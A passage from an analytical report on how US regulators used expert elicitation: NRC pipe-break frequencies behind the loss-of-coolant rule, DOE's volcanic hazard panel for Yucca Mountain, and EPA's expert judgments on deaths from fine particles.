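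The pipe-break team used geometric means for its main estimates because they came close to the median panelist's estimates. It then tested how much its choices affected the results, including the shape of the distributions, the correlations between answers and the correction for overconfidence. The averaging rule mattered most. Arithmetic averaging, or mixing the panelists' whole distributions as NUREG-1150 had done, produced significantly higher means and 95th percentiles than geometric averaging. The NRC team therefore did not recommend one set of frequencies for every purpose and left users to choose.

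Brothers defended the geometric mean with a numerical example. Five experts give frequencies close to 1 in a million, and a sixth gives 100 in a million. The arithmetic mean is 17.5 in a million, which nobody on the panel believes, while the geometric mean is 2.25 in a million. If the sixth expert instead gives a figure a hundred times lower than the rest, the arithmetic mean stays close to the other five estimates, at about 0.9 in a million, and the geometric mean drops to about 0.5 in a million. Most outliers in the pipe-break study were on the high side, so Brothers concluded that the geometric mean better preserved the majority view. He added that it would avoid needless costs, assuming the outlier was an anomaly.

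That assumption is the weak point of his argument. The NRC turned to elicitation because no one could say which panelist was right, and a lone high estimate might come from the one person who understood a new kind of cracking. Brothers's better reason for distrusting the arithmetic mean was that the panelists' expertise varied from question to question, so they might not deserve equal weight. But that is also a reason to doubt an equally weighted geometric mean. He acknowledged that every rule for combining experts' estimates is a compromise that requires judgment.

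The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing body of outside experts that advises the NRC, was more concerned about uncertainty that no average would capture. One of its subcommittees questioned the study team on 16 November 2004 (transcript in NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regulatory Policies and Practices Subcommittee*, 2004). George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting and had served on the Kouts committee, said the accepted frequencies seemed to change every five years or so. He said this created an uncertainty that nobody could quantify, and he thought the rule would need extra margin. He called the team's claim that its estimates would hold for about fifteen years "a pretty bold statement". Rob Tregoning of the NRC staff replied that this was only the third major evaluation and that the earlier two had been deliberately conservative.

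Graham Wallis, another member, called elicitation a "necessary evil" and warned that "you can't really make data out of nothing", though he did not accuse the team of doing so. Lee Abramson, the study's statistician, wanted the experts to give their best estimate with its uncertainty and the regulator to decide separately how much margin to add.

### From a frequency to a pipe size

The rule's drafters followed roughly that division. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the proposal that later revived the rule, explains their reasoning. They set the threshold at one break in 100,000 reactor-years and looked for the break size at which the 95th percentile of the elicited frequency, not the mean, fell to that level. This gave 6 to 10 inches for pressurised water reactors and 13 to 20 inches for boiling water reactors. Interpolating between the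 study's geometric-mean estimates gives about 6 and 13 inches, the bottom of each range. The higher figures probably reflect the sensitivity studies, which the staff had also considered.

They then raised the size to allow for uncertainty in the elicitation, for causes of failure that the panel had not considered, and for pipes especially prone to damage. They based the final choice on the plants' layout. In a pressurised water reactor, the transition break size became the size of the largest pipe attached to the main coolant loop, typically a surge line with an inside diameter of 10 to 11 inches. The main loop pipes are about 30 inches wide and have much thicker walls, so the attached pipes formed a natural boundary. In a boiling water reactor, it became the size of the larger of two attached lines, usually 18 to 24 inches across. For a break between 7 and 14 inches in a pressurised water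 reactor, the panel's mean estimate is roughly 6 to 50 times below the threshold. Because of this margin, the choice of average mattered less to the rule than to the published frequencies.

The staff considered a smaller size limit for the cooler pipes that return water to the reactor, because damage should progress more slowly in them. But the panel had not estimated frequencies for separate pipe systems, so the staff kept a single limit for the cooler and hotter pipes.

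The rule also protected against the possibility that the frequency was wrong. Operators would still have to show that the plant could survive a complete break of its largest pipe, but for breaks above the transition size they could use realistic assumptions and count on outside power and ordinary equipment. The advisory committee had asked for stronger protection against these larger breaks and tighter limits on plant changes made without NRC approval. According to the NRC's transcript of a 2010 committee meeting, the staff revised the rule to address both points.

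### Discontinued in 2016, revived in 2026

The NRC proposed the rule in 2005 and again, with revisions, in 2009. In 2010 the staff sent the commissioners a final draft, but the commission never issued it. In January 2016, during an agency-wide review of priorities, the staff put the rule on a list of work to drop, and the commissioners agreed that April. The NRC announced the decision in October in *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2016). Meanwhile, NRC analysts had also used the elicited frequencies, drawn from a draft of the study, in their standard risk models of operating plants.

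The rule returned because of a problem with fuel. Reactor operators want uranium enriched above the usual limit of 5 per cent uranium-235, partly so that fuel can stay in the reactor longer. But heavily used fuel can crumble. In a 2006 test at the Halden reactor in Norway, more than 40 per cent of the material in one very heavily used sample turned nearly to powder, and much of it escaped when the metal tube around it burst. In 2022 the commissioners approved work on a rule for higher-enriched fuel and told the staff to address this behaviour, and the staff chose to build on 50.46a. Under realistic assumptions about large breaks, an operator's calculations might show little or no fuel escaping. The fuel would behave no differently in an accident, so whether to accept the calculation depends on large breaks being as rare as the panel thought.

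The staff therefore rechecked the old frequencies in 2024. They recalculated four of the original base cases with a newer fracture model and got similar or lower results. They also estimated large-break frequencies from cracks and leaks recorded since 2005, and these were lower than estimates from the earlier record. They then held a small new elicitation among NRC specialists and two members of the original panel, and the two panelists judged the old figures conservative. This last check is weak because the panelists were assessing their own work. The leak records are better evidence because most of them postdate the panel, but analysts still need a model to estimate the frequency of large breaks from cracks and leaks.

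The elicited frequencies also depend on conditions that operators may change. The panel assumed that inspectors would keep examining the welds about once every ten years, but the industry is seeking longer intervals. A plant that uses the rule to raise its power may also run hotter and put more stress on its pipes. The proposal would therefore require sample inspections of the largest pipes and require each plant to show that the transition break size still applies, including an analysis of earthquakes with current data. Designs outside the original study, such as Westinghouse's AP1000, would need their own break sizes.

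In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to overhaul its regulations and adopt "data-backed thresholds" where feasible. On 1 July 2026 the NRC published the resulting package of more than 500 pages, which absorbed both the fuel rule and 50.46a. The agency accepted comments until 31 August and expected to issue a final rule in December (Marlin, 2026, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*). In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major reactor rule finalised under the order covered the use of test data from government reactor projects. The transition break size was still a proposal at that point, more than twenty years after the panel met.

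## Yucca Mountain: elicited volcano odds in a licence application

The pipe-break rule left a wide margin between the elicited frequencies and its threshold, but at Yucca Mountain, a ridge in southern Nevada, an elicited probability came within a factor of two of a legal cut-off. The Department of Energy (DOE) proposed to bury spent reactor fuel and other highly radioactive waste there and needed a licence from the NRC. Its application had to estimate how the repository would perform over thousands of years. Federal rules required DOE to analyse any event with at least one chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years, or one chance in 100 million a year. It could leave out anything less likely.

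*Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain* (Hinze, Marsh and colleagues, 2008) reports that Lathrop Wells, a small volcano about 20 kilometres south of the site, erupted 80,000 years ago. Older volcanoes stand in Crater Flat, the valley west of the ridge. Molten rock rises through the crust in thin upright sheets called dikes. A dike that cut through the tunnels could damage the waste containers, and an eruption could carry waste to the surface. The odds of this were hard to estimate because nobody had found a dike in the rock set aside for the repository, which left no past intrusions to count. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*, a report for the NRC by Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992), describes this lack of data as normal in the earth sciences, where processes are too slow and too large for anyone to observe enough events.

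### The NRC's objections to DOE's earlier elicitations

DOE had a poor record with elicitation. In 1989 NRC staff reviewed its plan for studying the site and complained that it relied too heavily on elicited judgment in place of data and analysis. They asked DOE to write criteria that would put measurement first. They later criticised two DOE studies, a 1991 analysis of the risks and benefits of exploring the Calico Hills rock and a 1992 assessment of the site's suitability, for how DOE had conducted the elicitations and how it had used the answers to decide what to investigate. The National Academy of Sciences and the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent federal body that reviews DOE's waste programme, raised concerns about bias and conflicts of interest. Critics also faulted DOE for relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors.

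DOE issued its own principles for expert judgment in 1995. NRC staff found that the document confused expert judgment, elicitation and peer review with one another, described no procedure, and did not address conflicts of interest.

In NUREG-1563, the 1996 guidance by Kotra and colleagues, the NRC staff tried to settle the dispute. The volcano question met at least three of its four conditions for considering an elicitation, because the data could not practically be obtained, the uncertainty was large and several models fitted the evidence. The guidance set out nine steps, in the usual order for an elicitation, from defining the objective to documenting the results. If the experts disagreed widely, DOE had to show how much this affected the repository's design or estimated performance. It also had to re-examine the results if new data appeared that might change the experts' minds.

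The staff's main fear was that DOE, which already planned to collect less data than it had once intended, would use expert judgment as an excuse not to collect more. The Review Board therefore asked the staff to name any issues so critical that DOE should settle them almost entirely with measurements, and to say when the cost of collecting data became prohibitive. The staff declined to do either, saying that the applicant should choose how to make its case and that they would judge the result. This left DOE to decide initially which data it could reasonably obtain, despite the staff's concern.

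The Board also asked whether the staff might reject an elicitation that had followed all nine steps. The staff said they might, for example if later analyses contradicted the experts, though a flawed procedure would still cast doubt on the conclusions. DOE told the NRC in May 1996 that it had no substantive disagreement with the procedure and that its newly completed volcano study had followed every step.

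### Ten volcanologists and a map

*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman 1996) describes the volcanic hazard study that DOE's contractors ran over about 18 months. The contractors asked 22 earth scientists for nominations, considered more than 70 names and invited 17 people, of whom ten accepted. Four declined for lack of time. Three others, including people from the University of Nevada and the NRC's research centre in San Antonio, declined because of possible conflicts of interest. Researchers from both institutions still presented rival models to the panel.

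Most of the panel came from universities or the US Geological Survey. It also included Bruce Crowe of Los Alamos National Laboratory, the lead author of DOE's earlier volcano estimates. NUREG-1563 allowed DOE to put its own contractors on a panel.

The experts worked together much more than the NRC's reactor panels had. They attended four workshops, visited the volcanoes on two field trips and gave two-day private interviews. At the last workshop they defended their interpretations to one another and saw their own calculated probabilities and the panel's combined result. They could then revise their interpretations, which helped them catch mistakes, but it also meant they knew what probabilities their assumptions produced before committing to them.

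The analysts estimated how often per year molten rock would enter the repository during the next 10,000 years, whether or not it reached the surface. They divided the region into one-kilometre squares, multiplied the expected rate of volcanic events in each square by the chance that a dike from an event there would reach the repository, and added up the results.

Suppose an expert expects one event every 500,000 years somewhere in a zone of 1,000 square kilometres. Each square kilometre then has two events per billion years. If an event in any of the 15 square kilometres nearest the repository has an even chance of sending a dike into it, the repository can expect 15 × 2 × ½ = 15 hits per billion years, or 1.5 chances in 100 million a year. If the expert instead ends the zone at the foot of the mountain, most of those 15 square kilometres fall outside it and the estimate drops sharply.

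Each expert had to decide which past volcanoes to count, how far back to look, where to draw the zones and how long the dikes might be. The experts gave weighted alternatives for many of these choices, and the analysts calculated a frequency for every combination.

### How close the estimate came to the cut-off

*Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* gave the following estimates, in chances per 100 million a year, where the cut-off is 1.

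| Expert | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| George Thompson | 3.3 | 0.72 to 7.4 |
| William Hackett | 3.0 | 0.56 to 7.8 |
| Michael Sheridan | 1.8 | 0.29 to 4.7 |
| Richard Fisher | 1.8 | 0.34 to 4.1 |
| Richard Carlson | 1.4 | 0.10 to 4.5 |
| Bruce Crowe | 1.1 | 0.074 to 3.5 |
| Mel Kuntz | 0.99 | 0.032 to 3.1 |
| George Walker | 0.58 | 0.097 to 1.5 |
| Alexander McBirney | 0.43 | 0.069 to 1.8 |
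| Wendell Duffield | 0.16 | 0.0087 to 0.43 |
| Panel, equal weights | 1.5 | 0.054 to 4.9 |

The panel's mean was one chance in about 67 million a year, or 1.5 in 10,000 over 10,000 years, which was one and a half times the cut-off. The top of the panel's 90 per cent range was about ninety times the bottom. Four of the ten experts had means below the cut-off, and nine had ranges that straddled it. Duffield, whose range lay entirely below it, relied mainly on the most recent eruptions and expected nearly all future ones to occur in Crater Flat.

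Because the margin was so small, modelling choices that would normally be minor could have changed the legal outcome. When the analysts treated each volcanic event as a point instead of a dike, the mean fell to 0.57, below the cut-off. The different ways of spreading future volcanoes across the map gave means within a factor of two of one another. That is good agreement for such a rare event, but the differences were still larger than the margin. Using a geometric mean to combine the ten experts' means would not have reversed the result, since it gives about 1.07, still just above the cut-off.

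The contractors also tested whether a different panel would have given a different answer by simulating 1,000 panels, each made up of ten members drawn at random from the existing ten, with repeats allowed. They concluded that repeating the study would not change the result significantly. That is fair for the size of the hazard but a little too confident for the legal test, because the same kind of draw from the ten means in the table gives an average below the cut-off about one time in fifteen. The simulation also assumes that the ten represented volcanologists in general, and the main evidence for this was the panel members' own opinion, given at the last workshop.

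Only about a third of the variance came from disagreement between the ten experts. The rest was each expert's uncertainty about their own models, and the largest part of that came from estimating a rate from very few volcanoes. Adding more volcanologists would not have reduced that part much. Coppersmith and Perman reasonably described the panel's work as interpreting about 15 years of field studies, and they rejected the idea that it was a substitute for data.

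DOE took the mean as its estimate and analysed volcanism in full. The elicitation therefore added to DOE's work, though the NRC's earlier complaints might have suggested the opposite. The estimate still mattered after the screening because DOE's model weighted the radiation dose from a volcanic event by the event's probability. An estimate ten times too low would make the expected dose from volcanism ten times too low.

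DOE's public statements left out most of the uncertainty. A Yucca Mountain Project fact sheet gave the chance of volcanic disruption as about one in 63 million a year, and the chance of no disruption as 99.9999984 per cent a year. The odds vary slightly between documents because DOE recalculated the 1996 mean as it changed the repository's layout. *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada* gives the mean as 1.6 chances in 100 million a year, and other later documents give it as 1.7.

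### New data and a second elicitation

In 1999 a magnetic survey suggested that more volcanoes might be buried under the sediment near the mountain. The 1996 panel had allowed for a few, but a larger number would imply a higher rate of eruptions. Drilling then tested some of the suspected sites, and DOE repeated the elicitation.

According to *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation*, the second result ranged from about 0.06 to 10 chances in 100 million a year. The mean was slightly higher than in 1996 and the median slightly lower. The new data were the kind that an applicant was expected to collect under NUREG-1563, and they barely changed the centre of the estimate. This suggests that the first panel had allowed sensibly for what it did not know, but it does not confirm the frequency itself, which nobody can check against events.

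The experts still had to make assumptions that drilling could not settle. One expert in *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) assumed that future volcanoes would form mainly within the Amargosa trough, a geological structure that includes Yucca Mountain. Duffield's 1996 model had put the mountain outside the most active zone.

The update came too late to support the application, which DOE had filed in mid-2008 using the 1996 distribution. The new report is dated September 2008, and DOE sent it to the NRC that autumn (Department of Energy's *Second Transmittal of Report* (2008)).

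### The staff's finding and the hearing that did not happen

William Hinze, a geophysicist on the panel that advised the NRC about the repository, said in 2005 that most scientifically acceptable estimates lay between one in 100 million and one in 10 million a year (*Panel reiterates chances slim of volcano affecting Yucca*, Las Vegas Sun, 2005). DOE's mean was near the low end of that range. Since the whole range was at or above the cut-off, the useful dispute was about how much weight to give volcanism in the dose calculation.

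Some researchers argued for a rate of up to one dike through the repository in a million years, nearly 70 times the panel's mean. The main objection is that this type of volcanism has occurred in the region for about 11 million years, so if that rate had been constant, about eleven dikes should already cut the repository rock. None has been found, which is hard to reconcile with rates above roughly one in five million a year.

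The Obama administration shelved the project in 2010, but the NRC later told its staff to finish their review. In October 2014 the staff published the volume on safety after the repository is closed, *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (NRC 2014). They found "with reasonable expectation" that DOE had met the requirements (Dillon 2014, *Yucca Mountain Design Meets NRC Regulatory Requirements, SER Volume Three Says*). That finding had to cover volcanism, because its estimated probability was above the cut-off below which DOE could leave an event out. A separate chapter reviews DOE's use of expert elicitation.

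Nevada, which opposed the repository, answered that the volume was only part of the safety case and that the remaining findings would show the site to be unsuitable (Dillon (2014), *In Wake of Latest SER Release, Nevada Pushes Back Against Yucca Suitability*). The staff completed the review in January 2015 and recommended that the commissioners not authorise construction (Power Magazine, *NRC Completes Yucca Mountain Safety Evaluation Report*). They recommended this because the government did not fully control the land and lacked the water rights it needed, not because of volcanic risk (Pahrump Valley Times, *Report gives Yucca positive review, stops short of full endorsement*).

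A final decision would still have required an addition to the environmental impact statement, hearings on the opponents' objections and new money from Congress (Power Magazine). The hearings mattered especially for the elicited number because OMB's Peer Review Bulletin, which sets minimum standards for reviewing important government science, largely exempts licensing proceedings. Nevada's lawyers could have challenged the panel's assumptions before a licensing board. Kotra and colleagues had warned in 1996 that nobody could predict how much weight such a board would give to elicited opinion.

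One question for the board would have been how far into the future the estimate applied. The staff's finding covered a million years, but the 1996 experts formally judged only the next 10,000, and some of them thought the rate of volcanism might rise or fall over longer periods. At the panel's mean rate, the chance of a dike reaching the waste within a million years is about 1.5 per cent.

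## Fine particles: EPA's elicitations on air pollution deaths

When EPA asked specialists how many deaths fine particles cause, they had studies to draw on, unlike the volcano panel, which had no past intrusion to count. Researchers had tracked deaths among several hundred thousand Americans in cities with cleaner and dirtier air, and the experts had to judge how far to trust those studies. For years EPA published the experts' answers beside estimates taken directly from the studies.

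Fine particles, or PM2.5, are airborne specks up to 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Engines and power plants emit some of them, and others form in the air from gases such as sulphur dioxide. Regulators measure their concentration in micrograms per cubic metre of air.

### Early trials on ozone, lead and lung damage

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set air quality standards that protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety". Staff in the agency's air office thought probabilities would help them decide what margin was adequate. During a review of the ozone standard in 1977 and 1978, they asked experts for probabilities linking ozone levels to several health effects. The staff had little experience and no formal protocol, and many scientists were sceptical. EPA's Science Advisory Board set up a subcommittee in 1979 to examine the method. After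 two trial elicitations on carbon monoxide, the board encouraged the agency in 1981 to try it again with lead.

For the lead study, which ran from 1983 to 1986, staff wrote and tested a protocol before using it. They asked experts how much given levels of lead would lower children's IQ and their haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A panel of EPA's outside scientific advisers reviewed the results favourably. The later study of ozone and lung damage covered children aged 8 to 16 and adults who work outdoors.

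According to EPA's task force, none of these elicitations was the basis for a regulatory decision. The agency made no formal decision after the lead assessment, for reasons unrelated to the elicitation, and it never intended the lung study to support its choice of an ozone standard. The method gained some acceptance among scientists through these trials, and the task force credited this to long collaboration with the advisory board.

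### Why one study's margin of error was not enough

By 2000, EPA's benefit estimates depended heavily on its estimates of deaths from fine particles. Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 per cent of the dollar benefits in the agency's reviews of the Clean Air Act and its analyses of major diesel engine rules. For the Clean Air Interstate Rule alone, avoided deaths were valued at $93 billion, according to *Expert Judgment about Uncertainty in PM2.5-Mortality* (Walker, Roman and colleagues, 2006), a presentation by the team that ran EPA's later elicitations.

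These calculations depended on one number, the percentage by which the death rate falls when the concentration of particles falls by one microgram per cubic metre. EPA took it mainly from a 2002 study by C. Arden Pope and colleagues, which followed volunteers recruited by the American Cancer Society and estimated the figure at about 0.6 per cent. To express uncertainty, EPA used the study's confidence interval, which reflects only chance variation in the sample.

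That interval leaves out most of what a sceptic would ask. Walker and colleagues listed the gaps:

- whether the particles cause the deaths at all, or only accompany something that does;
- whether there is a threshold, a concentration below which they do no harm;
- how much error comes from judging everyone's exposure by a few monitors;
- whether some kinds of particle are more toxic than others.

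A larger study would have a narrower interval and could still be wrong on every one of these points.

In 2002 a National Academies committee reviewed EPA's methods in *Estimating the Public Health Benefits of Proposed Air Pollution Regulations*. The committee approved of the overall framework but told EPA to account for several sources of uncertainty at once in its main analysis, not in side calculations. Where data were scarce or conflicting, it recommended using formal elicitation to obtain the probability distributions. It also asked EPA to distinguish clearly between the parts of an uncertainty estimate that came from data and those that came from experts.

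### The 2004 pilot

EPA responded by running a pilot study with OMB. The two agencies tied it to the final analysis of a rule on off-road diesel engines, so they had to finish within a year. They saved time by choosing the five experts from two existing Academies committees and by holding no workshops. Industrial Economics, the consulting firm that carried out the interviews, reported the results in *An Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2004).

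In a single day, each expert had to give one set of distributions for long-term exposure and another for short-term peaks. For long-term exposure, the median estimates ranged from about zero to a 0.7 per cent fall in deaths for each microgram reduction in exposure. Four of the five were 0.5 per cent or less, and the panel average was 0.33 per cent, roughly half the figure from the Cancer Society study. Three experts put the probability that the link was causal at 50 per cent or less, and the other two put it at 80 to 90 per cent.

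The elicitation widened the uncertainty, as the Academies had expected. The variance of the experts' combined distribution was nearly three times that of the two main studies pooled. In the diesel analysis, the central estimates for individual experts ranged from 3,900 to 18,900 deaths avoided a year by 2030. Walker and colleagues put those figures on a slide headed "We've Characterized Uncertainty. Now what?" and recommended that EPA write internal policies for using such numbers.

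Industrial Economics advised EPA to run the whole benefits calculation separately for each expert and combine the results only at the end, because averaging the five experts' answers had required further assumptions. Two of the experts had described effects that changed with the concentration. The firm also urged EPA to look into seed questions, since without them nobody could tell how much confidence each expert deserved. Outside reviewers wanted the experts to have a chance to talk to one another, and several disliked the combined figure.

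### Twelve experts and one question

The full study began in late 2004 and took almost two years. Its report, Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006), describes how the firm tried to keep itself and EPA from hand-picking the panel. The firm counted sixty years of publications on particles and health and asked the 32 most prolific authors to nominate experts. This yielded nine experts, most of them epidemiologists. EPA then asked the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation, for more names in biology and medicine, and the firm added three. The final panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one specialist in medicine.

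Peer nomination has a drawback in a small field, because people tend to name those who produced the evidence. The panel included Pope, Douglas Dockery, and Daniel Krewski. Dockery was lead author of the other central study, which had followed residents of six US cities, and Krewski had led a reanalysis of both studies. All three were well qualified, but they were judging their own work. Eight of the twelve panelists had been on the list of nominators, though nobody could nominate themselves.

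The main question was narrower than in the pilot. Experts estimated the percentage by which adult deaths from all causes would fall if the annual average concentration of fine particles fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre across the United States. They were to assume that every kind of particle fell in proportion and that housing and the population's susceptibility stayed the same. They gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their answer, plus a minimum and a maximum.

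The question fits the clairvoyance test fairly well, but the studies could not cleanly isolate the effect it asked about. One panelist pointed out that the question concerned particles alone, with other pollutants held constant. In real cities, particles and other pollutants rise and fall together because the same sources emit them.

Eight experts attended a full day of training and debate in January 2006, which included practice in giving probabilities. Another joined part of it by telephone, and three missed it. Between January and April, Katherine Walker, a specialist in elicitation, and Patrick Kinney of Columbia University, an expert on exposure to particles, interviewed each expert for about eight hours. They spent roughly half the time on the evidence before asking for any percentiles. Experts wrote each possible source of error on a card and ranked the cards by the size and direction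 of the error. Software drew each distribution as the expert built it and converted it into deaths nationwide, which the expert could compare with deaths from other major causes.

The panel met again in June to see everyone's answers without names attached. Four experts then revised their judgments, but only one changed his percentiles.

### Cause, thresholds and how the answers combine

Before estimating the size of the effect, each expert gave a probability that long-term or short-term exposure to fine particles causes deaths at the levels Americans breathe. Ten of the twelve put it at 90 per cent or higher. They cited the agreement among different kinds of study, the reanalysis that had confirmed the two main studies, falls in deaths after sudden drops in pollution, and new experiments on mice. The other two, Experts G and K, gave 70 and 35 per cent. Both argued that statistical associations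 alone could not establish a cause. K also suspected that the studies had not fully removed the effect of smoking, because they relied on questionnaires.

Several experts found this question hard. Some confused a 95 per cent probability with the 95 per cent confidence level that scientists conventionally use to reject chance as an explanation. They were uneasy to learn that answering 95 per cent meant accepting a one-in-twenty chance that particles killed nobody. Three experts gave exactly 95 per cent, so the convention may have influenced some of the figures.

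The experts disagreed less about thresholds. They generally accepted that an individual might tolerate some level of particles without harm, but people's tolerance varies so much that a large population would probably have no single safe level. Eleven of the twelve therefore included no threshold. Expert K gave even odds that one existed and, if it did, an 80 per cent chance that it lay at or below 5 micrograms per cubic metre.

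The probability of causation then has to be joined to the size of the effect. Seven experts gave their percentiles on the assumption that the link was causal and left the joining to EPA. Expert G was one of them. Imagine a city where 10,000 adults die each year and the concentration of particles falls by one microgram per cubic metre. If particles cause deaths, G's median effect of 1.0 per cent means 100 fewer deaths. If they do not, the cleaner air saves nobody. With a 70 per cent probability of causation, the expected saving is

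0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 deaths.

The full distribution puts 30 per cent of its probability at zero and spreads the remaining 70 per cent around 100, with a median of about 90. Its expected value of 70 is near the bottom of the range G considered likely if the effect was real, so it matches neither of the two possibilities he had in mind. The expected value is still the right figure for a cost-benefit study, which adds up expected gains over many decisions.

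The same step changes Expert K's estimate more. At higher concentrations his median effect was 0.7 per cent, or 70 deaths in the imaginary city, and his 35 per cent probability of causation reduces the expected number of deaths avoided to about 25. The median of his combined distribution is zero, because he thought it more likely than not that particles had no effect.

The other five experts included their doubts about causation in their percentiles, but not always consistently. Expert A put the chance of no effect at 5 per cent, so his 5th percentile should have been zero, but he gave 0.29 per cent.

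### The panel's answers against the two studies

The table below shows the fall in adult deaths for each one-microgram fall in the annual average concentration. Experts B, F, K and L gave separate answers for lower and higher concentrations, and the table shows their answers for the higher ones.

| Expert | Probability of causation | Median effect | 5th to 95th percentile | Percentiles allow for doubt about causation? |
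|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1.6% | 0.29 to 2.9% | Yes |
| B | 98% | 1.2% | 0.20 to 2.6% | No |
| C | 99% | 1.2% | 0.40 to 2.0% | Yes |
| D | 95% | 0.9% | 0.35 to 1.4% | No |
| E | 99% | 2.0% | 1.0 to 3.0% | No |
| F | 100% | 1.1% | 0.77 to 1.6% | Yes |
| G | 70% | 1.0% | 0.70 to 1.3% | No |
| H | 90% | 0.7% | 0 to 2.0% | Yes |
| I | 95% | 1.3% | 0.38 to 2.1% | No |
| J | 99% | 0.9% | 0.15 to 2.0% | Yes |
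| K | 35% | 0.7% | 0.10 to 1.3% | No |
| L | 99% | 1.0% | 0.20 to 1.6% | No |
| Cancer Society study | | 0.6% | | |
| Six Cities study | | 1.3% | | |

Ten of the twelve experts' medians lie between the two studies' estimates, and those of Experts A and E are higher than both. The summary at the front of the firm's report gives a range of 0.7 to 1.6 per cent for the medians, which omits Expert E's median of 2.0 per cent.

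The panel had two main reasons for going above the Cancer Society figure. First, that study had recruited too few people with little schooling, who seemed to suffer more from particles. Only 11 per cent of its volunteers had not finished high school, against 30 per cent of American adults in 1980. At the January workshop, Pope showed an unpublished calculation in which correcting for this raised the estimate by 30 to 50 per cent. Second, the study had measured exposure imprecisely, often using a single monitor for a whole metropolitan area, and such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is. A more detailed study of Los Angeles had found effects two to three times larger than the original study had. Nine experts allowed for exposure error in their medians.

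While the interviews were under way, preliminary results from a New York study did not match those of a similar study in Los Angeles. The experts discussed the New York results in June. Most thought they were too new to be given much weight, and nobody changed an answer because of them. Industrial Economics concluded that future projects needed a formal cut-off date for new evidence.

Some experts gave different answers for cleaner air, but the changes were mostly small. Below 7 micrograms per cubic metre, Expert F's median fell from 1.1 to 0.93 per cent. Below 16, Expert K's fell from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent. Expert L kept the same median below 10 but lowered his probability of causation from 99 to 75 per cent.

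Most of the experts' ranges were wider than the statistical margins in the studies, as the Academies had wanted. No single expert moved a pooled estimate of benefits by more than 8 per cent, so the result did not depend on one outlier, unlike the Livermore earthquake estimates. The average of the twelve medians was about 1.1 per cent, more than three times the pilot's average two years earlier. Industrial Economics attributed the rise mostly to new research but acknowledged that the change of panel may have contributed. The research and the panel changed at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

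### Deaths avoided, and where EPA put the numbers

EPA issued new fine-particle standards on 21 September 2006, the date on the final elicitation report. It tightened the daily limit to 35 micrograms per cubic metre and kept the annual limit at 15, according to its regulatory impact analysis (EPA 2006). The Clean Air Act does not allow the agency to consider cost when it sets these standards, so EPA could use the analysis to inform the public and OMB but not to justify the standards.

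The analysis applied each expert's distribution separately to the expected fall in pollution, as recommended in the pilot. The central estimates of deaths avoided in 2020 ranged from 1,200 for the sceptical Expert K to 12,700 for Expert E. The Cancer Society study gave about 2,500, and a 2006 follow-up of the Six Cities study gave about 5,700. The twelve experts' estimates average roughly 7,000, nearly three times the Cancer Society result. The experts' slopes were on average less than twice as steep as the Cancer Society study's, so other assumptions in the calculation must also have differed.

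EPA therefore had an estimate from a respected study that most of its expert panel thought was too low. According to EPA's task force, the agency considered making the experts' results its primary estimate but instead presented them alongside the studies' estimates. One reason was that the Science Advisory Board had specifically recommended the Cancer Society study for EPA's Clean Air Act reviews. Another was that the Academies had advised keeping data and opinion visibly separate. The task force's chart of the 2006 results shows the two studies on the left and the twelve experts on the right, under separate labels.

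That separation was sensible because a reader could ignore the experts and still have an estimate. It was less clear outside the analysis. The Congressional Research Service (2010) told Congress that EPA expected the 2006 standards to prevent 1,200 to 13,000 deaths a year, based on "several analytical approaches". Both ends of that range come from the elicitation, as the lowest and highest of the twelve experts' estimates, and the range does not show how the other ten answered.

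EPA used the pilot results in its analyses of the off-road diesel rule, the Clean Air Interstate Rule and guidelines on older industrial plants that cause haze. It used the 2006 results in its analyses of the particle standards and then of the proposed ozone standard of 2007. In June 2012, EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Proposed Revisions* (2012) still listed the elicitation among its sources for estimating premature deaths, along with the Six Cities follow-up and a newer study of the Cancer Society volunteers. It is unclear exactly when EPA later stopped using the experts' estimates.

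In all these rules, EPA could estimate the benefit without the elicitation and used the experts' judgments only to describe the uncertainty in that benefit.

### How the medians compare with later studies

Much larger studies published since then provide a partial check on the panel's estimates. In 2017 Qian Di and colleagues reported a result equivalent to about 0.7 per cent per microgram among about 61 million Americans enrolled in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. In 2019 Pope and colleagues found about 1.1 per cent among respondents to a national health survey. In 2020 Jie Chen and Gerard Hoek pooled cohort studies from around the world and found about 0.8 per cent.

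Ten of the twelve medians from 2006 are above the pooled figure of 0.8 per cent, plausibly because the panel put too much weight on the Los Angeles findings, which the first New York results had already called into question. The pilot experts, recruited two years earlier by similar methods for the same agency, erred in the other direction. Their average of 0.33 per cent is less than half the later pooled figure.

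The experts' ranges did better than their medians. Eleven of the twelve 90 per cent intervals contain 0.8 per cent, and only Expert E's lies wholly above it. Good calibration would produce about that result, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experts drew on the same few studies and their errors would tend to go the same way. Like the earlier studies, the later ones are observational, so they are a better test of the size of the association than of whether particles cause the deaths.

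### EPA stops putting a dollar value on the deaths

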